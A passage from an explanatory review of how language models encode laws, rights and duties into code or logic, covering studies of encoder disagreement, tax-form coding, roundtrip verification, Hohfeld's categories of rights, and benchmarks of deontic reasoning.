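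Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. The lower rate doesn't show that Qwen is the better encoder, because a model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right. Some disagreements may also come from the matching step, which nobody could check against a correct answer. Vernie and Grabmair point out that two legal experts would probably match the conditions differently too.

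Two of their stories show why someone has to look at the disagreements one by one. In the first, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans inferring race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four models concluded that the Act prohibits the system, and four that it does not. One camp read law enforcement as a separate exception, while the other required the data to have been lawfully acquired as well. The European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups also read the clause differently from each other, so this is a difference of reading. The camps disagreed about how the parts of a sentence fit together, not about how far any word extends, so the disagreement doesn't come from open texture.

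In the second story, a gym manager makes up a contract clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and later can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Under EU law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 found the clause unfair, but Kimi K2.5 did not. Its tree required the business both to have drafted the clause in advance and to be unable to prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair call this an error, because the rule about proof protects the customer and isn't a further condition the customer has to meet.

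Reading the law and what lawyers had written about it distinguished these cases, whereas counting votes would not have. The models had only the text of each provision, so some of their disagreements might disappear if they also had the related articles, official guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would normally consult.

### Tax forms

Encoders agree much more when somebody has already interpreted the law. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had seven language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into code. They chose forms instead of statutes because forms are written for ordinary taxpayers and need much less legal interpretation. A programmer can also check a form line by line.

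Models wrote a small function for each line, and the researchers ran the functions on worked tax returns. In their repair method, whenever a line differed from the worked return, the model rewrote the function for that line. They compared this with ordinary debugging, in which a model revises the program more freely after seeing the results. For the final test they used returns by professional accountants that the models had not seen. These are the shares of 2025 returns with every tested line correct:

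| Model | First attempt | After line-by-line repair | After ordinary debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 95% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives the size of the test as 51 returns, but these percentages suggest 40.)

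GPT-6 wrote much better code than GPT-5.5 on the first attempt, so errors of this kind may soon be rare. But repair is less dependable than the table suggests. On the 2024 forms, line-by-line repair raised GPT-5.5's score only from 29.4% to 35.3%, mainly because the model still got the refund line wrong, which made every return with a refund incorrect.

Even a perfect score leaves some of the code untested. The worked returns used for repair reached only 44% of the code's branches (the alternative paths it can take), and the final test reached about 73%. Han and colleagues therefore also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with the reference code for every possible input. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of these differences were the model's errors. The seventh was an error in the reference code, which gave certain widowed taxpayers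 a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

All seven disagreements had a correct answer that anyone could look up. This is strong evidence that a good model can encode rules accurately once an authority has settled what they mean. We can't infer that models would also agree on the statute behind the form, because the tax authority had already made the choices on which they might have differed.

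### Errors that nobody notices

An encoding can run without crashing and still state the wrong rule, which is harder to detect than a crash. Wiles saw this in a small study of the January 2024 version of GPT-4. He asked for four translations, and three produced code that ran but encoded the wrong norm. For a rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room, the code required everyone to leave. The model had written four tests, and three of them described people who did have to leave, so most of the results looked right. Wiles did not notice the error until he prepared the paper. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but the example shows why checking only that the code runs and gives sensible-looking answers is a poor test.

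Errors like this can be expensive. *Encoding legislation* mentions an Australian case in which thousands of erroneous welfare debts led to a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion. It recommends comparing encoded rules with legal doctrine early and regularly.

Translating a formula back into English is one way to look for silent errors when there is no correct answer to compare it with. In Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the meaning must have changed in translation, and a model tries to find and repair the faulty step.

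The test used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. Before any repair, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After up to three rounds of repair, they matched for 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first translation. When Claude was used to find the faulty step instead, the match rates for GPT-5.2's translations rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

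A match is only moderate evidence of a faithful translation. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, eight were also faithful and three had a detail wrong. So most of the failures in this small sample came from a step after the original formula was written.

Translating back also misses any error that carries through to the second formula. Suppose the first formula for "drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing lights" leaves out the lights. The English version will leave them out too, and the second formula will match the first. Similarly, if a rule is ambiguous, the first formula encodes one reading, the English version states that reading plainly, and the second formula repeats it. The method therefore can't find differences of reading and may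 hide them, since a rule with two defensible meanings can pass as easily as a clear one. Amrollahi and colleagues also gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each subject, which left fewer ways for the formulas to differ.

Lawyers can find errors that such checks miss. In Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), one AI agent wrote a story about data protection, a list of its facts and a set of rules for deciding it. Four other agents scored the result for realism, form, logic and law. Human reviewers selected 120 of the 400 samples that passed and divided them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert checked their work. The encodings were most reliable when a right depended on a short list of conditions, as with the right to take one's data to a competing service. They were less reliable for absolute rights, narrow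 exceptions and duties that someone breaks by doing nothing.

In one failed case, a manufacturer called SteelForm hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR allows the provider to process their health data for occupational medicine. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for data such as anxiety scores and medication. The AI agent had written one rule for the whole health programme, so the exception for the provider also covered the employer, and the encoded rules implied that SteelForm could use the data. The logic was valid, but the rule did not specify who held the liberty, in Hohfeld's sense. A format that required the encoder to name the holder might have prevented this mistake.

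In another error, the agent misclassified the facts. A customer of an online pharmacy left the box for marketing emails unticked, yet the agent recorded that the emails were necessary for the pharmacy's legitimate interests and that her rights did not outweigh those interests. The four checking agents missed this. Correct rules would not have helped, because they would have been applied to the wrong facts.

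This study is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur. The reviewers selected samples with little ambiguity, which would have removed many differences in interpretation. No two of the six reviewers judged the same sample, so Nguyen and colleagues report no figure for how often the reviewers would have agreed.

### Which studies can tell an error from another reading?

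To separate the two, researchers need encodings that disagree and someone who can check both against the law. Most of these studies have either the disagreement or the checker, but not both.

| Study | What the encodings were compared with | Errors | Differences of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit experiment | Other programmers' results | Mixed with differences of reading | Mixed with errors |
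| Vernie and Grabmair | Other models' encodings | Found if the models disagree and a lawyer reviews the case | Found in the same way |
| Han and colleagues | Worked returns and reference code | Found if a test reaches them | Not found, since each line has one accepted answer |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | The same model's second attempt | Found unless they survive the whole trip | Not found |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Judgments by reviewers and a legal expert | Found | Mostly removed when reviewers selected the samples |

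Only Vernie and Grabmair's method is designed to bring both kinds of disagreement to a lawyer's attention, and they discuss just two of their 148 selected cases in detail. So there is no good estimate yet of how many disagreements between encoders are errors. Better models should make fewer errors, as GPT-6 did with the tax forms, but reading the law more skillfully will not settle questions that it leaves open.

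These four studies of language models also mainly tested whether an encoder got the conditions and results right. None scored whether it recorded who a duty was owed to or who could waive it. The older work on extraction suggests these details may be harder to capture, because the text often leaves the other party out.

### Tests, comparisons and open terms

Test cases catch errors well when somebody has already settled the right answers, as the tax study shows. The tests need checking too, since both Wiles's tests and the reference tax code had faults. When a law has open texture, whoever writes down the expected answer also chooses how to read the law. For example, a test that lists a bicycle as banned from the park settles what the rule means for bicycles. This can be an advantage, because a council can discuss a list of 20 examples more easily than a page of code, but the council should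 then approve the answers instead of leaving them to the programmer.

Comparing several encodings helps identify the questions worth asking. Two trees can disagree on thousands of combinations of facts, but Vernie and Grabmair reduced the disagreements for ten provisions to 148 stories, which a lawyer could read in a few days. Comparison cannot reveal an error that all the encoders share. In the gym example, Kimi and GLM-5.1 disagreed about the result, but both treated the law's test for clauses drafted in advance as the definition of "not individually negotiated". That test covers only a default case, and the law leaves open other ways to reach the same conclusion. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked independently. Adding a human encoder or a few worked cases from a court would make the comparison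 more informative.

The remaining option is to leave a vague term open. The program contains "vehicles are banned from the park" and asks a person or a language model whether a particular object is a vehicle. The encoding of the British Nationality Act did this with "good character", and the eFLINT project did it with parts of the GDPR. Encoders can then agree on the rule without agreeing on whether a bicycle is a vehicle. But this only moves the disagreement from the people who write the rule to those who answer the question, and two park keepers might answer differently. A record of past answers would help them treat similar cases alike.

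Leaving terms open also doesn't help with the AI Act's exception or the speeding tickets, because there the encoders disagreed about the structure of the rule, such as which conditions belong together or what counts as one offence, and a program can't run until somebody has chosen a structure.

Unlike encoders of statutes, an organisation that writes rules for its own AI assistant can change the text. Suppose its policy is that only the person who asked for a booking may cancel it. Alice asks for a booking and goes on holiday. One encoder lets her deputy cancel it, and another doesn't. Both readings are defensible, but her manager can add a sentence about deputies, and then both encoders can write the same rule.

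## Does everyday talk of rights and duties fit the legal categories?

Much everyday talk about right and wrong fits Hohfeld's positions once somebody has worked out which position the speaker means. Some of it fits only if the encoder adds details the speaker never decided, and a few kinds of duty hardly fit at all. Nobody has the authority to rewrite this talk to make it clearer, as an organisation can with an unclear policy.

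### What a right to privacy could mean

People disagree about what privacy is even before anyone tries to encode it. Markovich and colleagues start with the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who in 1890 called it a right "to be let alone". For Alan Westin, it was people's claim to decide who learns what about them. Helen Nissenbaum objected that permission depends on its context, since someone who gives his HIV status on a dating app hasn't agreed to let insurers have it. (The app Grindr was fined €6.2 million in 2021 over a violation of this kind.) Beate Rössler was concerned about unwanted scrutiny, which a disabled person who needs a carer at home, for example, can't escape by keeping quiet.

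Suppose Maya has diabetes and would rather keep it private. Let D be the fact that she has it. K(b, D) means that b knows D, and "possible K(b, D)" means that b has access to the information, whether or not he has looked. A simple version of her right would be:

- O possible E(Maya, not possible K(b, D))

In words, it ought to be possible for Maya to make it impossible for b to find out. This gives her no right against anybody, because it doesn't specify who has to act. One could make it the state's duty, but a legislature makes rules and doesn't build software. Markovich and colleagues therefore have the state create a duty for someone else. If c is a company that holds Maya's health data, the formula becomes:

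- O(state→Maya) E(state, O(c→Maya) E(c, possible E(Maya, not possible K(b, D))))

The state has a duty to Maya to ensure that the company has a duty to her to give her a way of shutting b out. Every part of this is needed. If the company's duty were not owed to her, for instance, Maya could complain to the state but not to the company.

The formula also covers only one reading of the phrase. These are the main ones:

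| What Maya might mean | Position | What it requires of others |
|---|---|---|
| "I decide who can find out" | Claim-right | The company must give her a way to shut people out, and nobody may stop her from telling people if she wants to |
| "I don't have to tell you" | Liberty | Nothing, except that they have no ground for complaint if she stays silent |
| "You can't make me tell you" | Immunity | Nothing, because they have no power to put her under a duty to disclose |
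| "I can forbid you to pass it on" | Power | Those who unavoidably know must keep quiet once she forbids them to speak |
| "I want to know who has access" | Claim-right | The company must let her know whether a given person has access |

A system can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. An app that shows Maya which employees can open her file satisfies the last reading, but it doesn't let her remove anyone from the list. Or suppose a carer mentions Maya's diabetes to a neighbour before she has said whether he may. If she has only a power to forbid it, he hasn't wronged her, because she hadn't used that power yet. But if he had a duty of silence from the start, he has wronged her. Most people would probably want the duty of silence for medical facts and only the power to forbid for what Maya had for lunch, and "a right to privacy" doesn't distinguish between them.

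The formulas also leave things out. Markovich and colleagues deliberately set context aside, so the formulas can't yet express Nissenbaum's objection. Their immunity protects Maya from a person who tries to make her disclose something to him, but not from a parliament that orders her to disclose it to her insurer. Their version of Rössler's idea lets Maya forbid the carer to let her know D, but she already knows that she has diabetes and wants to stop his remarks about it.

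### Charity, patents and computers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives rich people's duty to donate to charity as an example of a duty owed to nobody in particular. A rich woman who gives nothing may be acting wrongly, but no particular poor person can complain that she owed him the money. Philosophers often call such a duty "imperfect", and a duty to a particular person "perfect". The difference matters after a breach, because someone who breaks a duty to a particular person has wronged that person, and normally has to apologise and make up for it.

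Markovich treats general duties the way she treats ownership, as a series of relations with every other person. She developed this approach for criminal law, where it makes some sense to think that everyone has a claim to other people's obedience. The result is odd for charity, because everyone in the world, including the other millionaires, would have a claim-right that the rich woman donate, and she would have wronged all of them by keeping her money.

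The better reply is to use a plain O for charity and leave the counterparty blank. Nobody could then release the person who owes the duty, and a system acting for her would have nobody to apologise to, which seems right. But Markovich already uses the plain O as shorthand for the long series of duties owed to each person. A program would need separate symbols for a duty to everyone and a duty to no one, or it would treat the duty of charity like the duty not to assault people.

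The long series works much better for rights against everyone. Hohfeld called these "multital" rights, and called rights against one person or a few, such as rights under a contract, "paucital". One of his examples is a patent, which gives its owner a claim-right against every other person that they not manufacture the invention. If she licenses one firm, only her relation with that firm changes, whereas a single entry such as "nobody may manufacture this" would need an exception for each licence. But Markovich's logic assumes a fixed, finite list of people, and a patent also binds firms that don't exist yet, so a programmer would have to write a general rule that adds each newcomer.

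Many familiar rights are also bundles. The owner of Whiteacre had a claim-right, a liberty, a power and an immunity, and owning a computer combines the same four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An encoder can represent the bundle by listing its parts, but can't tell from the word "right" which parts to list. The philosopher Carl Wellman suggested that each right has a core and further elements that may be present or absent. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which further elements a speaker had in mind.

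The scheme can also describe positions that nobody would call rights. H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a city council that has no power to award you a pension. You therefore have an immunity against being awarded one by the council, but it would be strange to call this immunity a right. So the word "right" must mean more than "one or more of Hohfeld's positions".

### Who holds the right?

There are two competing theories of what it means to have a right. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If you promise a friend something, she has a right because she can hold you to the promise or release you from it. According to the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, so your friend has a right because keeping the promise is good for her.

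The theories agree about most adults but disagree when someone cannot exercise control. Under the will theory, infants, animals and people in comas have no rights, because they cannot waive anything. The theory also implies that nobody can have a right they are unable to waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. Most people find both results hard to accept.

The interest theory avoids these results but has trouble with people who benefit without having a right. If your wife wins the lottery, you have a strong interest in the lottery paying her, yet it owes you nothing. The theory also has trouble with rights that don't rest on the holder's own interests. Parents may have a right to child benefit from the state, but the state pays it to serve their children's interests.

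In the following case, the choice of theory changes what an encoder writes. A hospital, h, has a baby's genetic test result and has to keep it confidential. A company offers the parents money for the result, and they sign a form that allows the hospital to share it.

An encoder who follows the will theory looks for the people who control the duty, and finds the parents:

- O(h→parents) not E(h, Share)

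When the parents sign, they waive their own claim-right. The hospital may then share the result, and the record lists nobody who could object. A will theorist can add that the law may still forbid the hospital from selling the result, but the baby would have no claim-right corresponding to that duty.

An encoder who follows the interest theory puts the baby in the same place:

- O(h→baby) not E(h, Share)

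The baby cannot waive anything, so the encoder needs another rule about who may waive for her and when. If parents may do so only for the baby's benefit, as when a specialist needs the result to treat her, their signature on the company's form has no effect. A hospital that shares the result would then wrong the baby, and any compensation would belong to her, not to the parents who made the deal.

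A designer would probably do best to store one entry for the person to whom the hospital owes the duty and another for whoever may waive it, along with any limits on waiving. Will theorists could still refuse to call the baby's position a right, but the program would behave correctly either way. A program that assumed everyone with a claim-right can waive it would wrongly wait for the baby's consent.

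This doesn't tell the encoder how to fill in the entries. Asking who benefits from a duty identifies too many right-holders, as the lottery shows, and asking who can waive it leaves out the baby. Philosophers have proposed other tests, such as asking who may demand that the duty be performed, but infants can't demand things either. Some have concluded from the long deadlock that there isn't a single concept of a right for the theories to explain.

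Separate entries also help with animals. Suppose a neighbour has a duty not to walk someone's dog without asking, and another not to kick it. He owes the first duty to the owner, who can waive it. On the interest theory, he owes the second to the dog, and nobody can waive it. If a program recorded both duties as owed to the owner, her permission would be enough to allow the kicking.

Duties to oneself fit the legal categories worst. The notation allows an encoder to write O(x→x) E(x, F). But someone who is owed a duty can normally release the person who owes it, so anyone who owed himself a duty could escape it whenever he liked. On Markovich's definition of a legal duty, he would also have a claim that the courts make him compensate himself. One reply is that duties to oneself can't be waived, just as a person can't waive the right not to be enslaved. Another is that they aren't directed,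 and "I owe it to myself to finish my degree" just means that the speaker has strong reasons to finish it. The second reply seems closer to what people usually mean, in which case the encoder should write a plain O or nothing.

### Taking the drug from the porch

Some rights give way in an emergency without disappearing. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a child who will die without a drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town, so nobody can ask you. Thomson thinks that we may break open the box and give the drug to the child. Doing so infringes your rights, because you had a right that we not do it. But she calls an infringement a violation only if it is also wrong, so we don't violate your rights.

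Her evidence is that we have to offer to pay for at least part of the damage afterwards. She asks why we would owe you anything if you had no right that we leave your box alone.

One objection to this is that we did act wrongly but have an excuse. Thomson replies that an excuse requires something like rage, panic or ignorance, and we might have broken the box calmly after weighing everything. A bystander would also be wrong to tell us that we ought not to break it.

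The other way is to build the exception into the right. On this view, which Shafer-Landau sets out, any case that seems to call for infringing a right really falls under an exception to it. Your right was only that your box stay closed unless a child needed the drug to survive, so we infringed nothing. A defender of this view can still explain the payment by saying you have a separate right to be repaid when someone uses the exception.

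For a program, the two views lead to different records. With a built-in exception, the duty to leave the box alone doesn't apply, and the record is empty unless somebody remembered to add the rule about payment. An encoder who follows Thomson keeps the duty in place. If we also owe it to the child to save him, the record is:

- O(we→you) not E(we, Break)
- O(we→child) E(we, Break)

These are consistent in Markovich's logic, because each pair of people has its own standard for what would be ideal between them. The logic doesn't determine which duty prevails, so the program needs another way to decide that. Once we have broken the box, the record still contains our unfulfilled duty to you, which gives the program a reason to leave you a note and offer to pay. However, the program would need to store "not fulfilled" and "acted wrongly" as separate facts, and the languages for norms usually treat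 an unfulfilled duty simply as a violation.

Thomson's version seems better for an assistant that must handle new emergencies, since nobody can write a repayment rule for every exception in advance. But her evidence is weaker than it looks. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out that the government must pay landowners when it takes their land for public use, but rarely has to pay people when a strong public interest overrides their other constitutional rights. So even if a debt afterwards suggests that someone had a right, the absence of a debt doesn't show that they had none.

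Thomson avoids the word "compensation" because she thinks the cost of saving the child should be shared fairly. If the box and the drug were worth $90 and two people broke in, you and they would each bear $30, so you would get $60 back. A program that automatically repaid your full loss would apply a different rule.

She also considers a version in which we reach you by phone and you refuse. If snapping an ordinary toothpick on your desk would save a life, we may snap it despite your refusal. But if the box and the drug are of immense value to you, she thinks, with some hesitation, that we must leave them alone. Her explanation is that a right becomes harder to override the more its holder values what it protects. If she is right, no fixed table of priorities can rank "property" against "life", because rights over two identical boxes can differ in strength.

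### What such talk looks like in AI data

The examples so far come from philosophers, who choose them with care. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a sample of less tidy moral talk. Its data set, ValuePrism, starts from 31,000 situations that people typed into the public demo of an earlier AI system, such as "robbing for eating" and "Calling your dad on his birthday". For each situation, GPT-4 listed values, rights and duties that might bear on it, producing about 218,000 entries, including 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties. It also wrote a short explanation for each entry and marked whether the entry supports the action, opposes it, or could do either.

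Three people checked each entry in a tenth of the data, and all three judged the entry good in 91% of cases. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to produce such lists. People preferred the lists from its largest version to GPT-4's in about 58% of comparisons.

Kaleido's list for "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times" includes a "Duty to express displeasure" in support of the honking. The table shows the results of trying to encode this duty and a few entries from ValuePrism.

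| Entry and situation | Who has the duty | To whom | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respect others' property (robbing to eat) | The robber | The owner of the food | The owner |
| Duty to survive (robbing to eat) | The robber | Himself | Himself, or nobody |
| Duty to consider animal welfare (giving a friend a dog) | The giver, the friend or both | The dog, or nobody | Nobody |
| Right to privacy (declaring all your income to the tax agency) | Presumably the tax agency | The taxpayer | The taxpayer, if it is a claim-right |
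| Duty to express displeasure (honking ten times) | The driver who honks | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the duty to respect property is easy to encode. The explanation for the dog includes a duty to give it a safe home, but doesn't specify whether that duty belongs to the person who buys the dog or the friend who receives it. An assistant helping to choose the present would need this information.

The duty to express displeasure has a bearer, the driver, but no plausible counterparty. If he owed it to the man who cut him off, that man could release him from it by saying that he would rather not hear the horn. If he owed it to other road users, it would be a duty to warn them, and his displeasure would be irrelevant. Perhaps he only has a liberty to honk, meaning that he owes nobody a duty to stay silent. But Kaleido's list also includes the other driver's right not to suffer harassment. That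 right might rule out repeated honking but not a single honk, and the open texture of "harassment" leaves the limit unclear. The explanation attached to the duty's entry is that the driver "may feel obligated" to show his displeasure, but feeling obligated doesn't establish that he has a duty.

The annotators' approval does not test any of this, because nobody asked them who had the duty, to whom, or who could waive it. They were asked to judge whether an entry was relevant, sensible and reasonable, and to accept it even if they disagreed, as long as someone else could find it reasonable. They also checked whether it supported or opposed the action. The 91% approval rate is good evidence that the entries are considerations people might bring up, which is what Sorensen and colleagues wanted, but it could be just as high even if no entry identified the other party to the right or duty.

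GPT-4 did mark each duty as perfect or imperfect, but the final data leaves out the marks. The paper prints ten randomly chosen situations with their marks. They contain 23 duties, 14 of them marked imperfect. If that were typical, most of the duties would have no counterparty, but the marks aren't reliable. GPT-4 marked the duty to care for your father's feelings on his birthday as imperfect, although it is plainly about him. It marked the duty to obey the law as perfect when someone was speeding to a hospital, and as imperfect when someone was stealing food.

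Another check shows that rights can be hard to match by name. The researchers searched ValuePrism for 41 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match for all but one. The exception was the right against interference with one's "privacy, family, home or correspondence", even though the income tax entry is called "Right to privacy". The researchers compared each right by hand with only the 20 entries a program rated closest. The program may have missed the match because that article of the Declaration also covers honour, reputation and other things.

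Kaleido can respond to permission without having an entry for it. In one example, consent could count for or against "Leticia kisses Marco", but it counted against the kiss once the researchers added "when he doesn't agree". So a model may pick up some of a waiver's effect from the description of a situation. But the researchers tried only a few such changes, and this one states the lack of consent outright, so it doesn't show that Kaleido could tell whose agreement counts.

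### Does encoding clear up moral talk or impoverish it?

These attempts suggest that encoding exposes confusion. For example, GPT-4 listed a right to privacy as a reason against declaring your income. If this means that the tax agency must not pass your data on, it is a claim-right, but it gives you no reason not to declare your income. If it means that you are at liberty to say nothing, it does oppose the declaration, but it conflicts with the legal duty to report your income, which is on the same list. The entry looks like a sensible objection in English, but the encoder has to choose between these two meanings.

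The entries for robbing someone in order to eat have a similar problem. They include both a right to food, "even if this means taking it from others", and a duty not to take other people's property. If the right is a liberty with respect to the owner, it is the absence of that duty, so the robber cannot have both. If it is a claim-right against the state, he can have both, but the right doesn't entitle him to take the owner's bread. Thomson offers another possibility, that the owner keeps his right and the robber's hunger overrides it. Someone who used the phrase "right to food" would learn something by having to choose among these meanings.

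Encoding can also test a whole moral argument. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that he has a claim-right to freedom and well-being, and that all other such agents have the same right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They found and fixed some minor faults, after which the argument was logically valid. This doesn't show that Gewirth's premises are true, and his critics mostly reject the premises or doubt that they mean what his argument requires.

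Using legal categories in ethics is legitimate in principle. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) took general ideas from law because she found them useful, but insisted that her own project was moral.

There is also good evidence for the opposite conclusion, that encoding loses part of what people mean. The biggest loss is how much a right matters. Your right not to be pinched and your right not to be killed have the same form, with only the act changed. But Thomson thinks that we may pinch you to save a cow from suffering, and that we may not kill you even to save a child. When people call something a right, they often mean mainly that it is important and that others shouldn't lightly set it aside. Hohfeld's scheme records who owes what to whom, but not how strong the duty is.

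A designer could add a number for the strength of each right. This would help distinguish the right not to be pinched from the right not to be killed, but Thomson doubts that a right has a fixed strength, since its strength may vary with the holder's circumstances and how she acquired the right. For example, your right to the box on your porch would need a different number if you had kept your mother's last letters in it.

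Encoding a right in these categories also loses the reason for it. A journalist may refuse to name her sources, and Joseph Raz explained this right by the public's interest in a free press, not by her own interest. Her liberty would be encoded the same way if it existed for her comfort. This makes no difference when the rule covers the case at hand, but it matters when she wants to hide a source who supplied her with advertising, because somebody then has to decide whether the right extends that far.

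Both conclusions seem correct, but for different uses. If an assistant has to decide whom to ask before it shares Maya's file, it needs to know who owes the duty, to whom, and who can waive it, so the vagueness of "privacy" is unhelpful. If it is helping her think through whether to tell her employer about her diabetes, the vague word is more useful, because she may not know yet which of the five things she wants. An encoder who keeps her original sentence beside the formula can later ask her which she meant.

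## How well do language models reason about duties and permissions?

Few designers would bother to translate a policy into logic if a language model could read it and reliably work out who has to do what. Recent models come close to this on short, clear inferences. Models have done much worse with long sets of rules, although most published scores come from models at least about a year old. Researchers have mostly tested obligations and permissions, and hardly ever powers or immunities.

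### Looking for a breach

One short test of reasoning about duties comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In one version, each of four cards describes a nurse, with one side showing whether blood was spilled and the other whether she wore gloves. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check whether anyone broke the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The right cards are "blood" and "no gloves", because only those could reveal a nurse who wore no gloves when blood was spilled. People do fairly well on rules like this one, but fewer than 10% choose the right cards when the rule is about odd numbers and capital letters.

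*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 puzzles about what someone must or must not do and 80 with arbitrary rules. Every model did better on the duty puzzles, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Three of the four models that reason step by step before answering got at least 97% of the duty puzzles right, and gpt-oss-120b got all 80.

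The weaker models tended to pick the cards whose words appeared in the rule and to ignore any "not". This habit happens to give the right answer when the rule is a prohibition. If nurses must not wear gloves, for example, the card to check is "gloves". The smaller gpt-oss-20b picked the card showing a possible breach in 95% of puzzles with a rule of this form, but in only 55% of those whose rule contained no "not". A test made up mainly of prohibitions would have greatly overstated this model's ability.

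### From "must" to "may"

In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models accepted this step and others like it, and compared the results with parallel inferences about knowledge, such as the step from "it is established that the climate is changing" to "there's a chance that it is". GPT-4o, the best of the five, got 84% of the inferences about duties right and 94% of those about knowledge. With a worked example of each pattern in the prompt, it got 97% right for duties and 92% for knowledge.

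The step from obligation to permission was one of the hardest for the models. In one item, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the proposed conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health." GPT-4o rejected the conclusion, which the answer key counts as a mistake. But "can choose to" suggests that you could also choose not to. Hohfeld's owner who must enter his own field is at liberty to enter it, but he can't choose whether to. GPT-4o's reading is arguably better than the answer key's, and Ozeki and colleagues trace many of these errors to how an item expresses permission. The models were still somewhat inconsistent, because they usually accepted the equivalent step in reverse, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

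Models also lose marks for following standard deontic logic. They tended to accept the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", the same inference that turned a duty to return a friend's car into a duty to return it or sell it. This step is valid in standard deontic logic but wrong according to the answer key, so a theorem prover using that logic would fail the item too. A low score on such items may mean only that the model's answers follow a different logic from the key's.

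GPT-4o did worse when the sentences contradicted common sense. Without examples, it got 94% of the duty items right when their content was sensible and 72% when it was not, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children." This result is more worrying for designers because many workplace rules are arbitrary, and an assistant has to follow them even when they look odd. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and the near-perfect scores on the card puzzles suggest that newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind.

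### Duties that aren't there, and duties without a "must"

A model has to recognise a duty before it can reason about one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, use the example "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which is advice rather than an obligation. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences and asked models whether each sentence was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. Its average rating of the strength of the obligation, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 0.1 to 4.9, while people's average rose from 1.9 to 3.3.

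Part of this effect comes from how the question is worded. A sentence with "must" in it is grammatically deontic, even if nobody is under a real obligation. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words, though several other models still said yes. Adding four labelled examples and a request to explain the answer also reduced the average rate across six models from 88% to 28%. In 110 stories about people who could not meet an obligation, the added words did not consistently change whether models thought the obligation still applied. So the added words affect how models label a sentence more than how they reason about a situation.

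The same experiment shows the opposite error, which may matter more. When sentences from a collection about duties lacked words like "must", GPT-4o found an obligation in only 6% of them. One such sentence describes a father of two who updates their emergency contact details at school. On average, people rated the collection 3.1 out of 5 for obligation, while GPT-4o rated it 0.3. Colleagues making promises to each other rarely write "must", so an assistant that relied on such words would miss many of the duties in an office chat.

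Language models can also mistake permissions for obligations. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model sorted the rules in institutional policies with 87% accuracy, but it labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. An agent that misread "staff may cancel unused bookings" this way would start cancelling them. In their own writing, models instead underuse the language of obligation. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that eleven models used words of obligation 13 to 34 times per 10,000 words when giving advice or moral judgments, compared with about 50 times for people. A user who has a duty may therefore be told only that fulfilling it would be a good idea.

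### Six thousand tasks with real rules

The hardest tests use real rules, which are longer and refer to one another. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task comes with the relevant rules, which take up about 6,000 tokens (word pieces) for tax. A model can either answer directly or write a program for a solver to run. The program is in Prolog, the language an earlier team used for the British Nationality Act.

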